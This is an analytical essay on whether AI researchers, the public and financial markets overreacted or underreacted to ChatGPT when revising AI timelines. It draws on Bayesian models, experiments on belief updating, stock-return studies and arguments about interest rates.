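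Forecasters hadn't expected that much spending. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters and the experts both predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost about $100 million to $180 million. A commenter on the Planned Obsolescence article noted that the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion. After GPT-4, Cotra expected a run costing more than $1 billion by 2025.

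Only unexpected spending should move a forecast, since a forecaster who had assumed a boom had already included its effect. Spending also can't keep growing at the same pace for long. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) expresses caution about extrapolating progress four years ahead, partly because growth in computing power will probably begin to slow around then. Investment may therefore raise the chance that AGI arrives during the boom more than the chance that it arrives afterwards.

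### How much evidence a 13-year shift needs

A simple model connects the likelihood ratio to the median date. Suppose that in a fast scenario HLMI has a constant 6.7% chance of arriving each year, which makes the median wait 10 years. In a slow scenario the chance is 1.4% a year and the median wait is 50 years. If a forecaster gives the fast scenario a probability of *w*, her probability that HLMI still hasn't arrived after *t* years is

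*w* × 2^(−*t*/10) + (1 − *w*) × 2^(−*t*/50)

Her median wait is the value of *t* at which this equals one half. If she starts with 20% on the fast scenario, it is about 36 years, close to the 37 years in the 2022 survey of researchers. The table shows her forecast after evidence of different strengths.

| Likelihood ratio | Probability of fast scenario | Median wait | Chance of HLMI within 10 years |
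|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 20% | 36 years | 20% |
| 1.1 | 22% | 35 years | 21% |
| 2 | 33% | 28 years | 25% |
| 3 | 43% | 23 years | 29% |
| 6 | 60% | 17 years | 35% |

A ratio of 3 brings her median forward by 13 years, as in the surveys. It brings forward the date at which she gives a 10% chance by only a year and a half, compared with two years for the researchers.

The same revision looks much smaller in the last column. A ratio of 3 raises the chance of HLMI within ten years from 20% to 29%. Alexander's example of a modest revision, from about 21% to 27.5%, uses a ratio of 3.3. Someone who accepts his arithmetic can't call the researchers' 13-year shift an overreaction just because of its size.

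The result depends on the scenarios' medians and on the starting probability of the fast scenario. If the slow scenario has a median of 100 years, a ratio of 1.5 produces a 13-year shift. If the two medians are 20 and 44 years, the forecaster starts from almost the same overall median as before but needs a ratio of about 11 for that shift. With the original medians and a 5% starting probability, she needs a ratio of 6. At 50%, her overall median is already 20 years and can't fall by 13, because it can't go below the fast scenario's median of 10. A constant yearly chance is also unrealistic. If the chance in each scenario grows in proportion to the time elapsed and the scenario medians stay at 10 and 50 years, a ratio of 3 moves the overall median by 18 years.

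In the model, investment shortens the wait in both scenarios. If unexpected spending cuts both medians by a fifth, to 8 and 40 years, the overall median falls from 36 to 29 years, even though the forecaster still puts 20% on the fast scenario. If she also applies a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of the fast scenario, the overall median falls to 22 years, so moderate evidence and a moderate speed-up are together enough to produce the whole shift.

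### What each group had reason to change

People who followed AI closely had reason to move their forecasts perhaps a year earlier because of ChatGPT's capabilities, and somewhat further for GPT-4. The scale of demand and investment was a better reason to revise, unless they had already expected it. Those who moved their median 13 years earlier because of ChatGPT's conversational ability alone probably overreacted.

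For machine-learning researchers in general, a ratio of 2 or 3 is defensible, because many were reacting to the results of 2022 as well as to the chatbots. If a researcher thinks that a run of surprises like Chinchilla, Minerva and GPT-4 had a 15% chance if HLMI is near and a 5% chance if it is far off, the ratio is 3. The 5% may be too low, because models might pass exams quickly and still take decades to learn most jobs. A researcher who finds that likely should use a higher figure, which lowers the ratio. The researchers' 13-year shift was therefore reasonable if exam results are strong evidence of progress towards HLMI, but too large otherwise.

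ChatGPT gave the most new evidence to the public, since many people had never used a language model before. Someone who had dismissed earlier reports as hype could reasonably make a large revision to their forecast. But ChatGPT improved on earlier models far more in ease of use than in capability, and newcomers were the least able to tell the two apart.

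## When do people and markets react too much or too little?

People tend to overreact to weak or unreliable evidence and to underreact to strong evidence, especially when it builds up over many observations. Psychologists have found this pattern in experiments where they knew the right answer, and economists have found signs of it in asset prices. The pattern is harder to apply to ChatGPT, because whether it predicts overreaction or underreaction depends on how strong the evidence was, and people disagree about that.

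### Conservatism

In classic experiments from the 1960s, participants saw poker chips drawn from one of two bags, one mostly red and the other mostly blue, and estimated the probability that the chips came from the red bag. Ward Edwards, one of the psychologists behind this work, concluded in his 1968 review, *Conservatism in human information processing*, that people revised their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough. They needed roughly two to five observations to change their minds as much as one should have.

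Suppose 70% of the chips in one bag are red and 30% in the other. Drawing three red chips in a row from a bag picked at random justifies 93% confidence that it is the mostly red bag. Someone who updates on three chips only as much as one chip justifies would say 70%.

Edwards concluded that the main cause was probably that people combined evidence poorly. They understood what each chip meant by itself, but they didn't multiply the odds enough times. *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) found in three experiments that people were less conservative when each chip was less informative.

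### Strength and weight

Other psychologists found that people also make the opposite error and draw bold conclusions from small samples. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky offered an explanation for both errors in a 1992 study. They distinguished the strength of evidence (how extreme it is) from its weight (how reliable it is). A letter of recommendation has strength if it is glowing and weight if the writer knows the candidate well. Griffin and Tversky proposed that people pay too much attention to strength and too little to weight.

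They tested this on 16 Stanford students, according to an early draft of the study in Tversky's *Decision Under Conflict* (1990). The students imagined a coin that landed on one side in three out of five spins, without knowing which side. For each of 12 sets of spins, they saw the results and gave the probability that the coin favoured heads. The student with the most accurate answers won $20.

The correct answer depends only on how many more heads than tails there are, since each extra head multiplies the odds by 1.5. The students instead responded mainly to the proportion of heads.

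| Heads | Tails | Correct probability | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 77% | 85% |
| 6 | 3 | 77% | 67% |
| 10 | 7 | 77% | 60% |
| 5 | 0 | 88% | 93% |
| 19 | 14 | 88% | 60% |

Participants were overconfident after three heads in a row and badly underconfident after 33 spins. In a statistical fit to their answers, the strength of the evidence (how lopsided the results were) counted for nearly six times as much as its weight (the number of spins), although the two should count equally.

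Two more of their experiments are relevant to AI forecasts. In one, students overreacted to evidence for a hypothesis that had started out very unlikely. The 40 students learned how common each bias was among coins of a given type, then saw the results of ten spins of one coin. When only one coin in ten favoured heads, six heads and four tails justified a 20% probability that this coin favoured heads, but the median answer was 45%. When one coin in three favoured heads, the same spins justified 53%, and the median answer was 50%.

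The other experiment tested whether people compare hypotheses or only ask how well the evidence fits one of them. Fifty students saw nine heads in 12 spins and estimated the probability that the coin was a type that lands heads 60% of the time. When the alternative was a fair coin, the correct answer was 72% and the median answer was 75%. When the alternative was a coin that lands heads only 25% of the time, the correct answer was 99.8%, but the median rose only to 80% because students mostly ignored the alternative. A forecaster who makes the same mistake with ChatGPT will consider how well it fits fast progress but not how well it fits slow progress.

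### Weak signals and strong signals

For decades, most psychologists thought the usual error in experiments of this kind was underreaction. Augenblick and colleagues noticed that few researchers had tested how people react to weak evidence. A review of the field listed over 500 experimental conditions of the simplest type, and in every one the signal pointed the right way at least 60% of the time.

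In an experiment with two decks of cards, 500 people recruited online saw evidence of 16 different strengths. They started from even odds, so a card that was right 55% of the time should have moved them to 55%. Participants overreacted when the card was right less than about 60% of the time and underreacted when it was right more than two-thirds of the time. They treated the weakest cards as if they were twice as strong as they were. The estimated point where overreaction turned into underreaction was 64%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8.

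When the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio was *S*, the average participant behaved as if it were 0.88 × *S*^0.76. We can apply this formula to the likelihood ratios considered earlier for ChatGPT, using a forecaster who starts with a 20% probability that AI progress is fast.

| Correct ratio | Ratio a typical participant would use | Correct probability | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
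| 1.1 | 1.16 | 22% | 22% |
| 2 | 1.95 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 2.6 | 43% | 39% |
| 6 | 4.0 | 60% | 50% |

These errors have little effect when the evidence is weak. In the earlier two-scenario model of HLMI, using a ratio of 1.16 instead of the correct 1.1 makes the median date about half a year too early. When the correct ratio is 3, people underreact, and the date moves by 11 years instead of 13. If people misjudge the strength of evidence about AI only as much as these participants misjudged cards, their errors can't explain a large overreaction to ChatGPT. The comparison is loose because participants could calculate the correct ratio from the decks, while AI forecasters have no similar way to calculate it.

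Participants who scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking made smaller errors in both directions, and errors shrank over the 12 rounds. Practice may also help outside the laboratory. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues) found that the best forecasters in a four-year tournament made frequent, small revisions.

Augenblick and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in real-money markets, using over 5 million transactions on a sports-betting exchange and over 4 million daily prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. Prices in these markets imply a probability for each outcome. If traders update correctly, these probabilities should move, on average, by as much as uncertainty falls.

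The probabilities moved too much when the outcome was far off and each day's news provided little information about it. They tended to move too little near the end, when the news was more informative. Option prices reflect traders' dislike of risk as well as their beliefs, but sports bets showed the same broad pattern. A forecast of HLMI in 2047 resembles an option months from expiry in that a week of AI news provides very little information about the outcome.

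### Detecting a change of regime

The coins and decks in these experiments stay the same throughout, but ChatGPT may have been a sign that the pace of AI progress had changed. Companies also have to judge whether a new technology is a sign of wider change. Xerox moved resources into X-ray chip manufacturing in the late 1980s because it expected an industry-wide shift that didn't happen. Schwinn dismissed the mountain bike as a fad and lost its lead in the American bicycle market.

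Massey and Wu (2005) studied this problem experimentally in *Detecting Regime Shifts*. A computer drew balls from a bin of mostly red balls, and before each draw there was a fixed chance that it would switch permanently to a bin of mostly blue ones. After each ball, participants estimated the probability that the switch had happened. They knew the chance of a switch, which ranged from 2% to 20% per draw, and the mix of colours in each bin, which ranged from 60/40 to 90/10.

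A blue ball is strong evidence of a switch if switches are common and the bins are very different, and weak evidence if switches are rare and the bins are similar. Massey and Wu expected people to respond to the ball and neglect the system that produced it, which they called system neglect. If so, people would underreact most in the first case and overreact most in the second.

In the first study, 40 people at the University of Chicago underreacted in 11 of the 12 conditions. When switches were frequent and the bins distinct, they should have revised their estimates by a median of 23 percentage points after a blue ball, but revised them by 12. When switches were rare and the bins similar, they should have revised them by 6 points, but revised them by 2. In a second study, 32 students overreacted when switches were rare and the bins similar, and underreacted when switches were frequent and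 the bins distinct. A tendency to avoid extreme answers couldn't explain this, because every sequence justified a probability of about 40% to 60%.

In the third study, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball. They should have started predicting blue once a switch was more likely than not. In the most stable and noisy condition, they started when the chance of a switch was only 11% on average. In the most unstable and precise condition, they waited until it was 90%.

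Across all conditions, the students in the third study changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have, whereas participants in the first study mostly revised too little. Massey and Wu suggest that this is because people can adjust a probability slightly from their previous answer, but can only keep a prediction of red or blue or switch it entirely. The same news might therefore lead a researcher to revise a median date too little but abandon a project too soon.

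### Share prices

Economists usually can't say how much a share price should have moved on a piece of company news, so they look at how it moves afterwards. Investors probably underreacted if the price keeps moving in the same direction, and probably overreacted if it moves back.

De Bondt and Thaler (1985), in *Does the Stock Market Overreact?*, looked for reversals in the monthly returns of companies on the New York Stock Exchange from 1926 to 1982. At the end of each of 16 three-year periods, they picked the 35 shares that had done best compared with the market and the 35 that had done worst, then followed both groups for another three years. The past losers beat the market by 19.6% on average. The study only included companies with at least seven years of data, most of which were large and established, so small, obscure firms can't account for the result.

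The reversal came mostly from the losers. According to Alpha Architect (2015), they beat the past winners by 24.6%, but the winners trailed the market by only about 5%. Clements (2009) repeated the test for 1983 to 2003 and found a larger imbalance. Losers beat the market by 53.7% over three years, before adjusting for risk, while winners trailed it by 4%. Investors seem to have been much too gloomy about failing companies but only slightly too hopeful about successful ones. The ChatGPT shock was a run of successes for AI, so these results are weaker evidence that people overreacted to it than the 24.6% gap suggests.

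Over shorter periods, prices tend to drift in the direction of the news. Bernard and Thomas (1989) ranked companies each quarter by how far above or below expectations their earnings were. According to EventStudyTools' *Earnings Announcements*, they found that over the 60 trading days after the announcement, shares in the tenth of companies with the best surprises earned about 4.2% more than shares in the tenth with the worst. The gap was positive in 41 of the 48 quarters from 1974 to 1985, and larger surprises led to more drift. Investors apparently noticed the news at once but took months to absorb all of it.

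A single theory can produce both overreaction and underreaction. In *Investor Sentiment*, the economists Nicholas Barberis, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny model an investor who misunderstands company earnings. Earnings in the model follow a random walk, so past changes don't help predict the next one. But the investor believes that a company is always in one of two regimes. In one, good surprises tend to be followed by bad ones, and in the other, by more good ones.

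After a single good surprise, the investor expects some of it to be undone, so he underreacts and doesn't bid the price up enough. The price then drifts upwards when the reversal doesn't come. After several good surprises in a row, the investor decides that the company is in the trending regime and overreacts, bidding the price too high. The next few results disappoint, and the price falls back.

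Defenders of efficient markets reply that neither pattern proves investors made mistakes. An economist needs a theory of normal returns to call a return abnormal, and that theory may be wrong. Past losers, for example, may have earned more because they were riskier. Jegadeesh and Titman (1993) summarise the objections that risk and company size might explain De Bondt and Thaler's result, and that the losers outperformed the winners only in Januaries, which overreaction does not easily explain.

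In 1998, Eugene Fama, the best-known defender of efficient markets, observed that researchers had found apparent overreaction about as often as apparent underreaction, which is what chance would produce. He also argued that most long-run anomalies disappear when researchers make reasonable changes to their methods.

The reversals survived some of these objections. *Measuring Abnormal Performance* still found extreme losers beating extreme winners by 5% to 10% a year over five years after adjusting for company size and sensitivity to the market, though the effect was much stronger among small firms. The drift is harder to explain away. Buying the stocks with the best surprises and betting against those with the worst made money in 11 of the 16 quarters in which the market fell, so the profits don't look like a reward for bearing risk. Even Fama called the drift the "granddaddy of underreaction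 events", as Fink (2020) notes. The evidence is therefore stronger for underreaction to single announcements than for overreaction to long runs of success.

### Professional forecasters

Surveys of professional forecasters avoid the problem of risk, because economists publish their predictions of inflation or growth directly. Researchers can then compare each forecast error with the revision that came before it:

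outcome − new forecast = *a* + *b* × (new forecast − old forecast) + noise

If *b* is positive, forecasters underreacted. Outcomes tend to be higher than forecast after upward revisions and lower after downward ones, so forecasters should have revised further. If *b* is negative, they overreacted by revising too far. If it is zero, revisions don't help predict errors. Suppose a forecaster raises her inflation forecast from 2% to 3%, and inflation after such revisions averages 3.5%. Then *b* is 0.5, and she made only two-thirds of the revision she should have.

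*Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (Coibion and Gorodnichenko, 2015) ran this regression on the average professional forecast of US inflation. It found a *b* of about 1.2, which means the average forecast moved less than half as far as it should have. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer, 2020) ran it on both average and individual forecasts of many economic variables. The averages again underreacted, but *b* was negative in most of the results for individuals, which indicates overreaction.

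These results are compatible because each forecaster sees different, imperfect information. Suppose inflation is about to rise by 2 percentage points. Each forecaster receives a noisy signal of the rise and knows that half of the variation in such signals is noise. The best response is to revise the forecast by half the signal. Across many forecasters the noise cancels out, so the average signal is 2 points and the average forecast rises by 1. Inflation then exceeds the average forecast by 1 point, so *b* is 1 even though every forecaster reacted correctly.

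Now suppose every forecaster overreacts, revising by 70% of what their signal suggests. The average forecast rises by 1.4 points and is still 0.6 points too low, so *b* for the average is about 0.4. For individuals, *b* is about −0.3, because the people with the most misleading signals revised the most. The average forecast therefore appears to underreact even though every forecaster overreacted.

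People who study AI forecasts mostly see averages. The Metaculus median and the pooled HLMI date each combine forecasts from many people, who had read different papers and tried different systems. Because of these differences, the combined date can keep moving earlier after a piece of news even if the individuals didn't underreact. This effect is probably weaker for ChatGPT than for inflation, since anyone could try the same chatbot.

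No one can run this regression on HLMI forecasts until HLMI arrives, and even then there would be only one outcome. Regime shifts can also make errors predictable even when forecasters are rational and fully informed, as the title of *Predictable Forecast Errors in Full-Information Rational Expectations Models with Regime Shifts* (2024) indicates. For example, a forecaster who rightly allows for a return to slow progress will seem too cautious for as long as fast progress lasts.

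### What the findings predict for the chatbot shock

Most of these findings could predict either error, depending on how someone describes the shock.

| Finding | Overreaction if | Underreaction if |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatism | — | the evidence was a series of results that people had to combine |
| Strength and weight | ChatGPT was striking but a poor guide to HLMI | the evidence was an undramatic but reliable trend |
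| Weak and strong signals | the correct likelihood ratio was below about 1.8 | the ratio was above about 1.8 |
| Change of regime | the pace of AI progress rarely changes and demonstrations are unreliable signs of it | the pace often changes and demonstrations are reliable signs |
| Share prices | the shock came at the end of a long run of good news | the shock was a single informative announcement |
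| Professional forecasts | the forecast is one person's | the forecast is a group average |

Several of the findings suggest that people would have revised their forecasts too little before ChatGPT. The scaling laws and the benchmark results of 2020 to 2022 were reliable but undramatic, so people who combine evidence poorly, and who respond more to its strength than to its weight, would have underreacted to them. Suppose four such results each had a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Together they should have raised a 20% probability of fast progress to 56%. Someone who needed three results to update as much as one warranted would have reached only 30%, and would still have had catching up to do when ChatGPT appeared.

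The findings lead to conflicting predictions about how the public reacted to ChatGPT. For someone who had ignored AI until then, ChatGPT could have been strong evidence, with a ratio of perhaps 6. The card experiment implies that this person would treat the ratio as about 4 and so underreact. Griffin and Tversky's work implies that they would overreact if they responded to how impressive the conversation was rather than to how much it revealed about machines' ability to do jobs. The card experiment can't settle this because playing cards aren't impressive. Overreaction seems more likely, since newcomers had little basis for judging reliability.

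For AI researchers, the correct ratio was perhaps 2 or 3, slightly above the crossover in the card experiment, which implies a slight underreaction. But researchers who neglected their starting probability could have overreacted by much more. Suppose a researcher gave fast progress only a 10% chance and then saw evidence with a ratio of 2.25, the same as six heads and four tails. The correct new probability is 20%, but a researcher who responded as the students did would go to 45%. In the two-scenario model, that would bring the median date for HLMI forward by about 21 years instead of 7. The 45% figure relies on about 20 students who had just been told the starting probability, and a researcher may hold more firmly to a view formed over years.

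Massey and Wu's results also point towards overreaction, though less firmly. The researchers' forecast date for HLMI had barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so most of them apparently saw the outlook as stable. A chatbot is also a noisy sign of when machines will be able to do every task. Someone who thought AI had been changing quickly since the early 2010s would call the same situation unstable, which would make underreaction more likely.

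The findings from finance imply different paths for forecasts after ChatGPT. If its release was like an earnings announcement, forecasts should have kept moving to earlier dates for some time. If it was like the end of a long winning streak, they should have moved part of the way back over the next three to five years. The two-regime investor would have revised too little after the first surprises of early 2022 and too much by the time GPT-4 came out. But extrapolation is a mistake for this investor only because earnings in the model have no trend. The loss of language models had fallen steadily for years as computing power increased, so a forecaster who concluded in 2023 that progress would continue may have been right to do so.

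## How did stock and bond markets react to ChatGPT?

In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, shares in American companies whose work it could speed up rose almost 5% compared with shares in companies whose work it couldn't. The gain had not reversed three months later, so there is no sign of a brief overreaction. Some economists think long-term interest rates are a better guide to when AI will transform the economy. Those rates have tended to fall around major AI releases, although the simplest theory predicts that they rise when investors expect advanced AI sooner.

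### How an event study works

Economists measure the effect of news on prices with an event study. They choose an event window, the days over which investors probably absorbed the news. They then estimate the expected return, which is how each share would have moved without the news, and subtract it from the actual return. The difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − *β* × market return

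Here *β* (beta) is how far the share usually moves when the whole market moves 1%, estimated from the months before the event. Suppose a share has a *β* of 1.5 and the market falls 2% during the window. The expected return is −3%, so if the share rises 1%, its abnormal return is 4%.

An abnormal return measures only the part of the news that surprised investors. If investors fully expected a product, its launch should not move prices. ChatGPT's launch is therefore better to study than GPT-4's, which investors knew was coming.

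The main difficulty in measuring the reaction to ChatGPT is separating it from reactions to other news in the same window. On the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, Jerome Powell, the chair of the US Federal Reserve, signalled smaller interest-rate rises, and the S&P 500 share index rose about 3%. Subtracting the market's usual effect on a share removes much of the effect of such news, but not all of it if some companies are unusually sensitive to interest rates. A longer window gives investors more time to work out what an event means, but also includes more unrelated news. Economists can reduce the problem by averaging over many events, or by comparing companies that the other news should affect equally.

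### Companies whose work ChatGPT could do

Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, compared companies by how much of their employees' work ChatGPT could speed up. They used GPT-3.5 to classify 19,265 tasks from a US database of occupations, counting a task as exposed if ChatGPT, or software built on it, could at least halve the time it took without lowering quality. They averaged the results within each of 923 occupations, then used public online profiles to estimate how many people each company employed in each occupation. IBM was among the most exposed large companies, while Starbucks, Walmart and UPS were among the least.

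They sorted companies into five groups by exposure and calculated the return from buying shares in the top group and betting against those in the bottom group, giving larger companies more weight. They measured returns from 30 November to 14 December 2022, when Twitter users were discussing ChatGPT most intensely.

The most exposed companies beat the least exposed by 0.45% a day. The gap was 0.44% after adjusting for the market and 0.35% after adjusting for five common risk factors, such as company size. It was about as large without technology companies, or when comparing only companies in the same industry, so investors were not just buying firms that sold AI products. The gap was larger for companies that already held a lot of data.

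Eisfeldt and colleagues found no significant gap just before or just after the window. The early gain persisted, and the exposed companies gained again in early March 2023, shortly before GPT-4 came out. In the study's first version, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) reported a total gain of over 9% by the end of March. The second gain could be a response to news about GPT-4 or a delayed response to ChatGPT. The researchers favour the first explanation but couldn't test it with another event study because investors had anticipated GPT-4's release.

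The absence of a reversal is moderate evidence against overreaction. Three months is a short time, since the reversals De Bondt and Thaler found took three years. But later business results also supported the investors' judgment. After ChatGPT's release, the more exposed companies cut job advertisements for exposed occupations further than other companies did, and their reported profits increased more.

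The study covers one event, so unrelated news that favoured office work over shops and restaurants could have produced part of the gap. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers 29 model releases. It ranked companies by how closely their shares had followed a weekly measure of AI consumption. The shares that had followed it most closely did better than the others in narrow windows around the releases.

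By early 2026, investors had begun to see exposure to AI as a threat to some companies. Robeco's *Divergent* describes sharp falls in the shares of financial firms, property brokers, freight companies and data providers, whose services investors feared AI would replace. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) studied the shares of 31 companies around news about AI agents on 24 February. Over three days, sellers of older business services did about 2.6 percentage points worse than the others, but the sample is small enough that the gap could be chance. The same AI capability can raise a company's profits by cutting its costs or lower them by helping its competitors, so even strong confidence in AI doesn't move all exposed shares in the same direction.

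### Nvidia and Chegg

Nvidia makes the chips that most AI companies use. It was worth about $420 billion when OpenAI released ChatGPT and about $3.5 trillion in late January 2025. That month the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones and seemed to need much less computing power. A week later, on 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value.

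The fall didn't last. On 27 August 2026 Nvidia was worth more than $5.4 trillion, about 13 times its value at ChatGPT's release, according to The Brussels Times' *Nvidia gains $360 billion in market value* (2026). The company had just reported that its quarterly revenue and profit had more than doubled. It also forecast 70% revenue growth for its next financial year, compared with the 45% analysts had expected.

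Investors undervalued Nvidia in late 2022, but that doesn't prove that they underreacted to ChatGPT, because much of the later rise was a response to orders and profits that nobody could have seen at the time. Nvidia's share price is also a poor measure of AI timelines. DeepSeek's cheaper way to train capable models was evidence of faster progress, yet it lowered the share price because investors expected AI companies to need fewer chips.

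Some of Nvidia's largest price moves had nothing to do with AI progress. In November 2026, the company gained more than $950 billion in market value in a day when Jensen Huang returned as chief executive, according to Sputnik's *Nvidia Market Cap Adds Almost $1Trln After Huang's Return* (2026). That gain was larger than the loss after DeepSeek's release.

Chegg, which sells homework help to students, is the best-known early loser. When it reported results on 1 May 2023, it said ChatGPT was slowing its growth in new customers. Its shares fell 48% the next day, from nearly $18 to about $9. By the end of 2024 they were below $2, so the first fall was not too large.

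Students had been able to use ChatGPT for homework for five months before Chegg reported those results, which suggests that investors were slow to react. But investors didn't know until May how many students would stop paying, and Chegg later faced better chatbots and AI summaries in search results. Nvidia's and Chegg's share prices both fit drift better than reversal, but the two companies are famous because their shares moved so far in one direction, so they can't show how a typical company's shares behaved.

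### Why share prices don't reveal dates

A share price depends on both how much investors expect a company to earn and when. Suppose investors discount future profits by 7% a year and would otherwise expect a company's profits to stay constant. Its shares should rise about 5% if they expect AI to raise its profits permanently by 5% starting now, by 10% starting in ten years, or by 20% starting in twenty. An observer who sees only the 5% rise can't tell which they expect.

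None of the three cases requires machines that can do every job. A 5% gain for companies with many office workers is what we might expect if investors thought ChatGPT would save some labour costs. That gain is compatible with HLMI arriving in 2035, in 2100 or never.

*Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* and its companion papers, by the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish, give two more reasons for caution about inferring timelines from share prices. If investors expected AI to cause human extinction, shares should fall. If they expected it to make everyone rich, future profits would be larger, but investors would discount them more heavily, so shares could rise or fall. A commenter on the stock-price essay objected that chip shares had been a useful signal. Nvidia had risen about 161% in less than a year, as much as Chow and colleagues thought a successful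 long-term bet on interest rates could earn.

### The argument from interest rates

In January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that investors did not expect transformative AI within the next 30 to 50 years. They reasoned that such an expectation would raise real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation. People who expect to be far richer in the future, or dead, have less reason to save today. With fewer people willing to lend, borrowers have to offer higher rates, so the argument applies whether investors expect AI to turn out well or badly.

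A standard equation, the Ramsey rule, describes the relationship:

*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

The real interest rate depends on people's impatience and risk of death (*ρ*), on expected economic growth, and on how strongly people prefer steady consumption over time (*σ*). Chow and colleagues set *ρ* to 1% and *σ* to 1. Growth of 2% a year then gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. At the end of 2022, the real rate on both 10-year and 30-year US government bonds was only 1.6%.

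The 31% figure assumes that investors are certain of explosive growth. Suppose instead that they see a probability *p* that transformative AI arrives before a bond matures in *T* years, and that an extra dollar would then be worthless to them because they would be either dead or too rich to need it. They would pay only 1 − *p* times as much for the bond, which would raise its yearly yield by about −ln(1 − *p*) / *T*.

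| Chance of transformative AI before the bond matures | Added to 10-year real yield | Added to 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

These figures are close to the maximum, because money would probably keep some value after AI transformed the economy. Even so, a 50% chance within ten years is hard to reconcile with a real yield of 1.6%. Chow and colleagues also conclude that investors were most clearly rejecting timelines of ten years or less.

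Smaller differences are much harder to detect. In the earlier two-scenario model, evidence that moves the median date for HLMI 13 years earlier raises the chance of HLMI within ten years from 20% to 29%. That would add about one percentage point to the 10-year real yield. But the yield had already risen by more than 2.5 points between March and December 2022, while the Federal Reserve was raising rates to fight inflation. A change in timelines as large as the one in the surveys of AI researchers could easily be indistinguishable from ordinary movements in rates.

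Chow and colleagues support their theory with data from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, where higher long-term real interest rates tended to come before faster growth. The academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), adds inflation forecasts from 89 countries and finds a similar relationship. But none of these countries has ever grown at close to 30% a year, so the data can't show what rates would do if investors expected such growth.

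The evidence on extinction is more indirect. In a study from Malawi, for example, people saved more and invested more in education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives.

Chow and colleagues give two possible explanations for low interest rates. Transformative AI may be far away, or investors may be badly wrong, in which case someone who knows better can profit by betting that rates will rise. They consider the first explanation a reasonable default because investors have so much money at stake.

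That default is weaker for AI than for most subjects. A bet on rising interest rates pays off in time only if other investors change their minds before AI arrives. If they change their minds too late, the investor who made the bet may be dead, or so rich that the winnings hardly matter. Investors who expect AI soon therefore have less reason to correct the price than investors who expect, for example, a rise in inflation.

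### Bond yields around model releases

Interest rates depend on many things besides AI, so it helps to look at how they change when AI news arrives. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) did this for US government bonds in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*. Their July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. They measured yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after it, starting early because outside experts often get access to a model before its release.

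Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before a release, and yields were still lower six weeks after it. Yields on inflation-protected bonds followed the same pattern, so a change in expected inflation doesn't fully explain the fall.

Overlapping news is a serious problem because the 30 windows, each about three months long, all fall within 38 months. Andrews and Farboodi used a regression to separate the effects of neighbouring releases. To test whether chance could explain the falls, they repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. The random dates rarely produced falls as large as the real ones in the 30 days centred on a release. Over the full 60 days, they did so often enough that chance remains a plausible explanation once we allow for the number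 of bonds tested.

Splitting the releases by how forecasts moved made the pattern clearer. The median date on Metaculus's main AGI question moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around 13, and yields fell significantly only around the 17. This result held after controlling for economic surprises and stock-market volatility. It also didn't depend on any one release, which matters because Silicon Valley Bank collapsed four days before GPT-4 came out. However, the result was no longer statistically significant without certain pairs or trios of releases.

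Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares moved unusually after the releases, possibly because stock investors had come to expect them. Schubert told a conference that the market eventually anticipates new models (Atlanta Fed, *Research Spotlight 2*, 2026).

### What falling yields could mean

The blog Marginal Revolution answered "No" to the question in the title of Andrews and Farboodi's study. In the simple theory, lower yields mean investors expect less growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi calculated that, to explain the fall in yields, the average release would have had to lower expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lower the yearly chance of extinction or limitless abundance by 0.098 points. Across 30 releases, those would add up to 1.5 and 2.9 points.

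They find such large effects surprising and the theory's assumptions implausible. It would also be strange if investors became more doubtful about AI around the same releases that made Metaculus forecasters expect it sooner. Something other than investors expecting AI later probably explains at least part of the fall.

One possible explanation is inequality. If AI enriches shareholders while threatening everyone else's wages, worried workers may save more and buy safe bonds, which lowers yields even as growth speeds up. The economist Caleb Maresca has modelled both rising and falling interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people who expect AI to replace workers rush to build up wealth before it arrives, and interest rates rise substantially. In a later paper, as described by the newsletter Blockworks, growth jumps from 2% to 11% a year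 while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Chow and colleagues had anticipated the inequality objection, arguing that the wealthy have the most influence on asset prices and that growth of 30% would have to benefit almost everyone.

Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) propose in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that investors expect AI to increase tax revenue and so make US government debt safer. If so, the cost of insuring that debt against default should also have fallen around the releases. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign that it did.

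Another objection, from Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that growth's effect on saving depends on the kind of growth people expect. If growth only meant more of today's goods, a very rich person would have little use for another dollar. But AI might also create goods that nobody can buy now, such as treatments that add decades to life. People who expect such goods have a reason to save for them, so rates might not rise.

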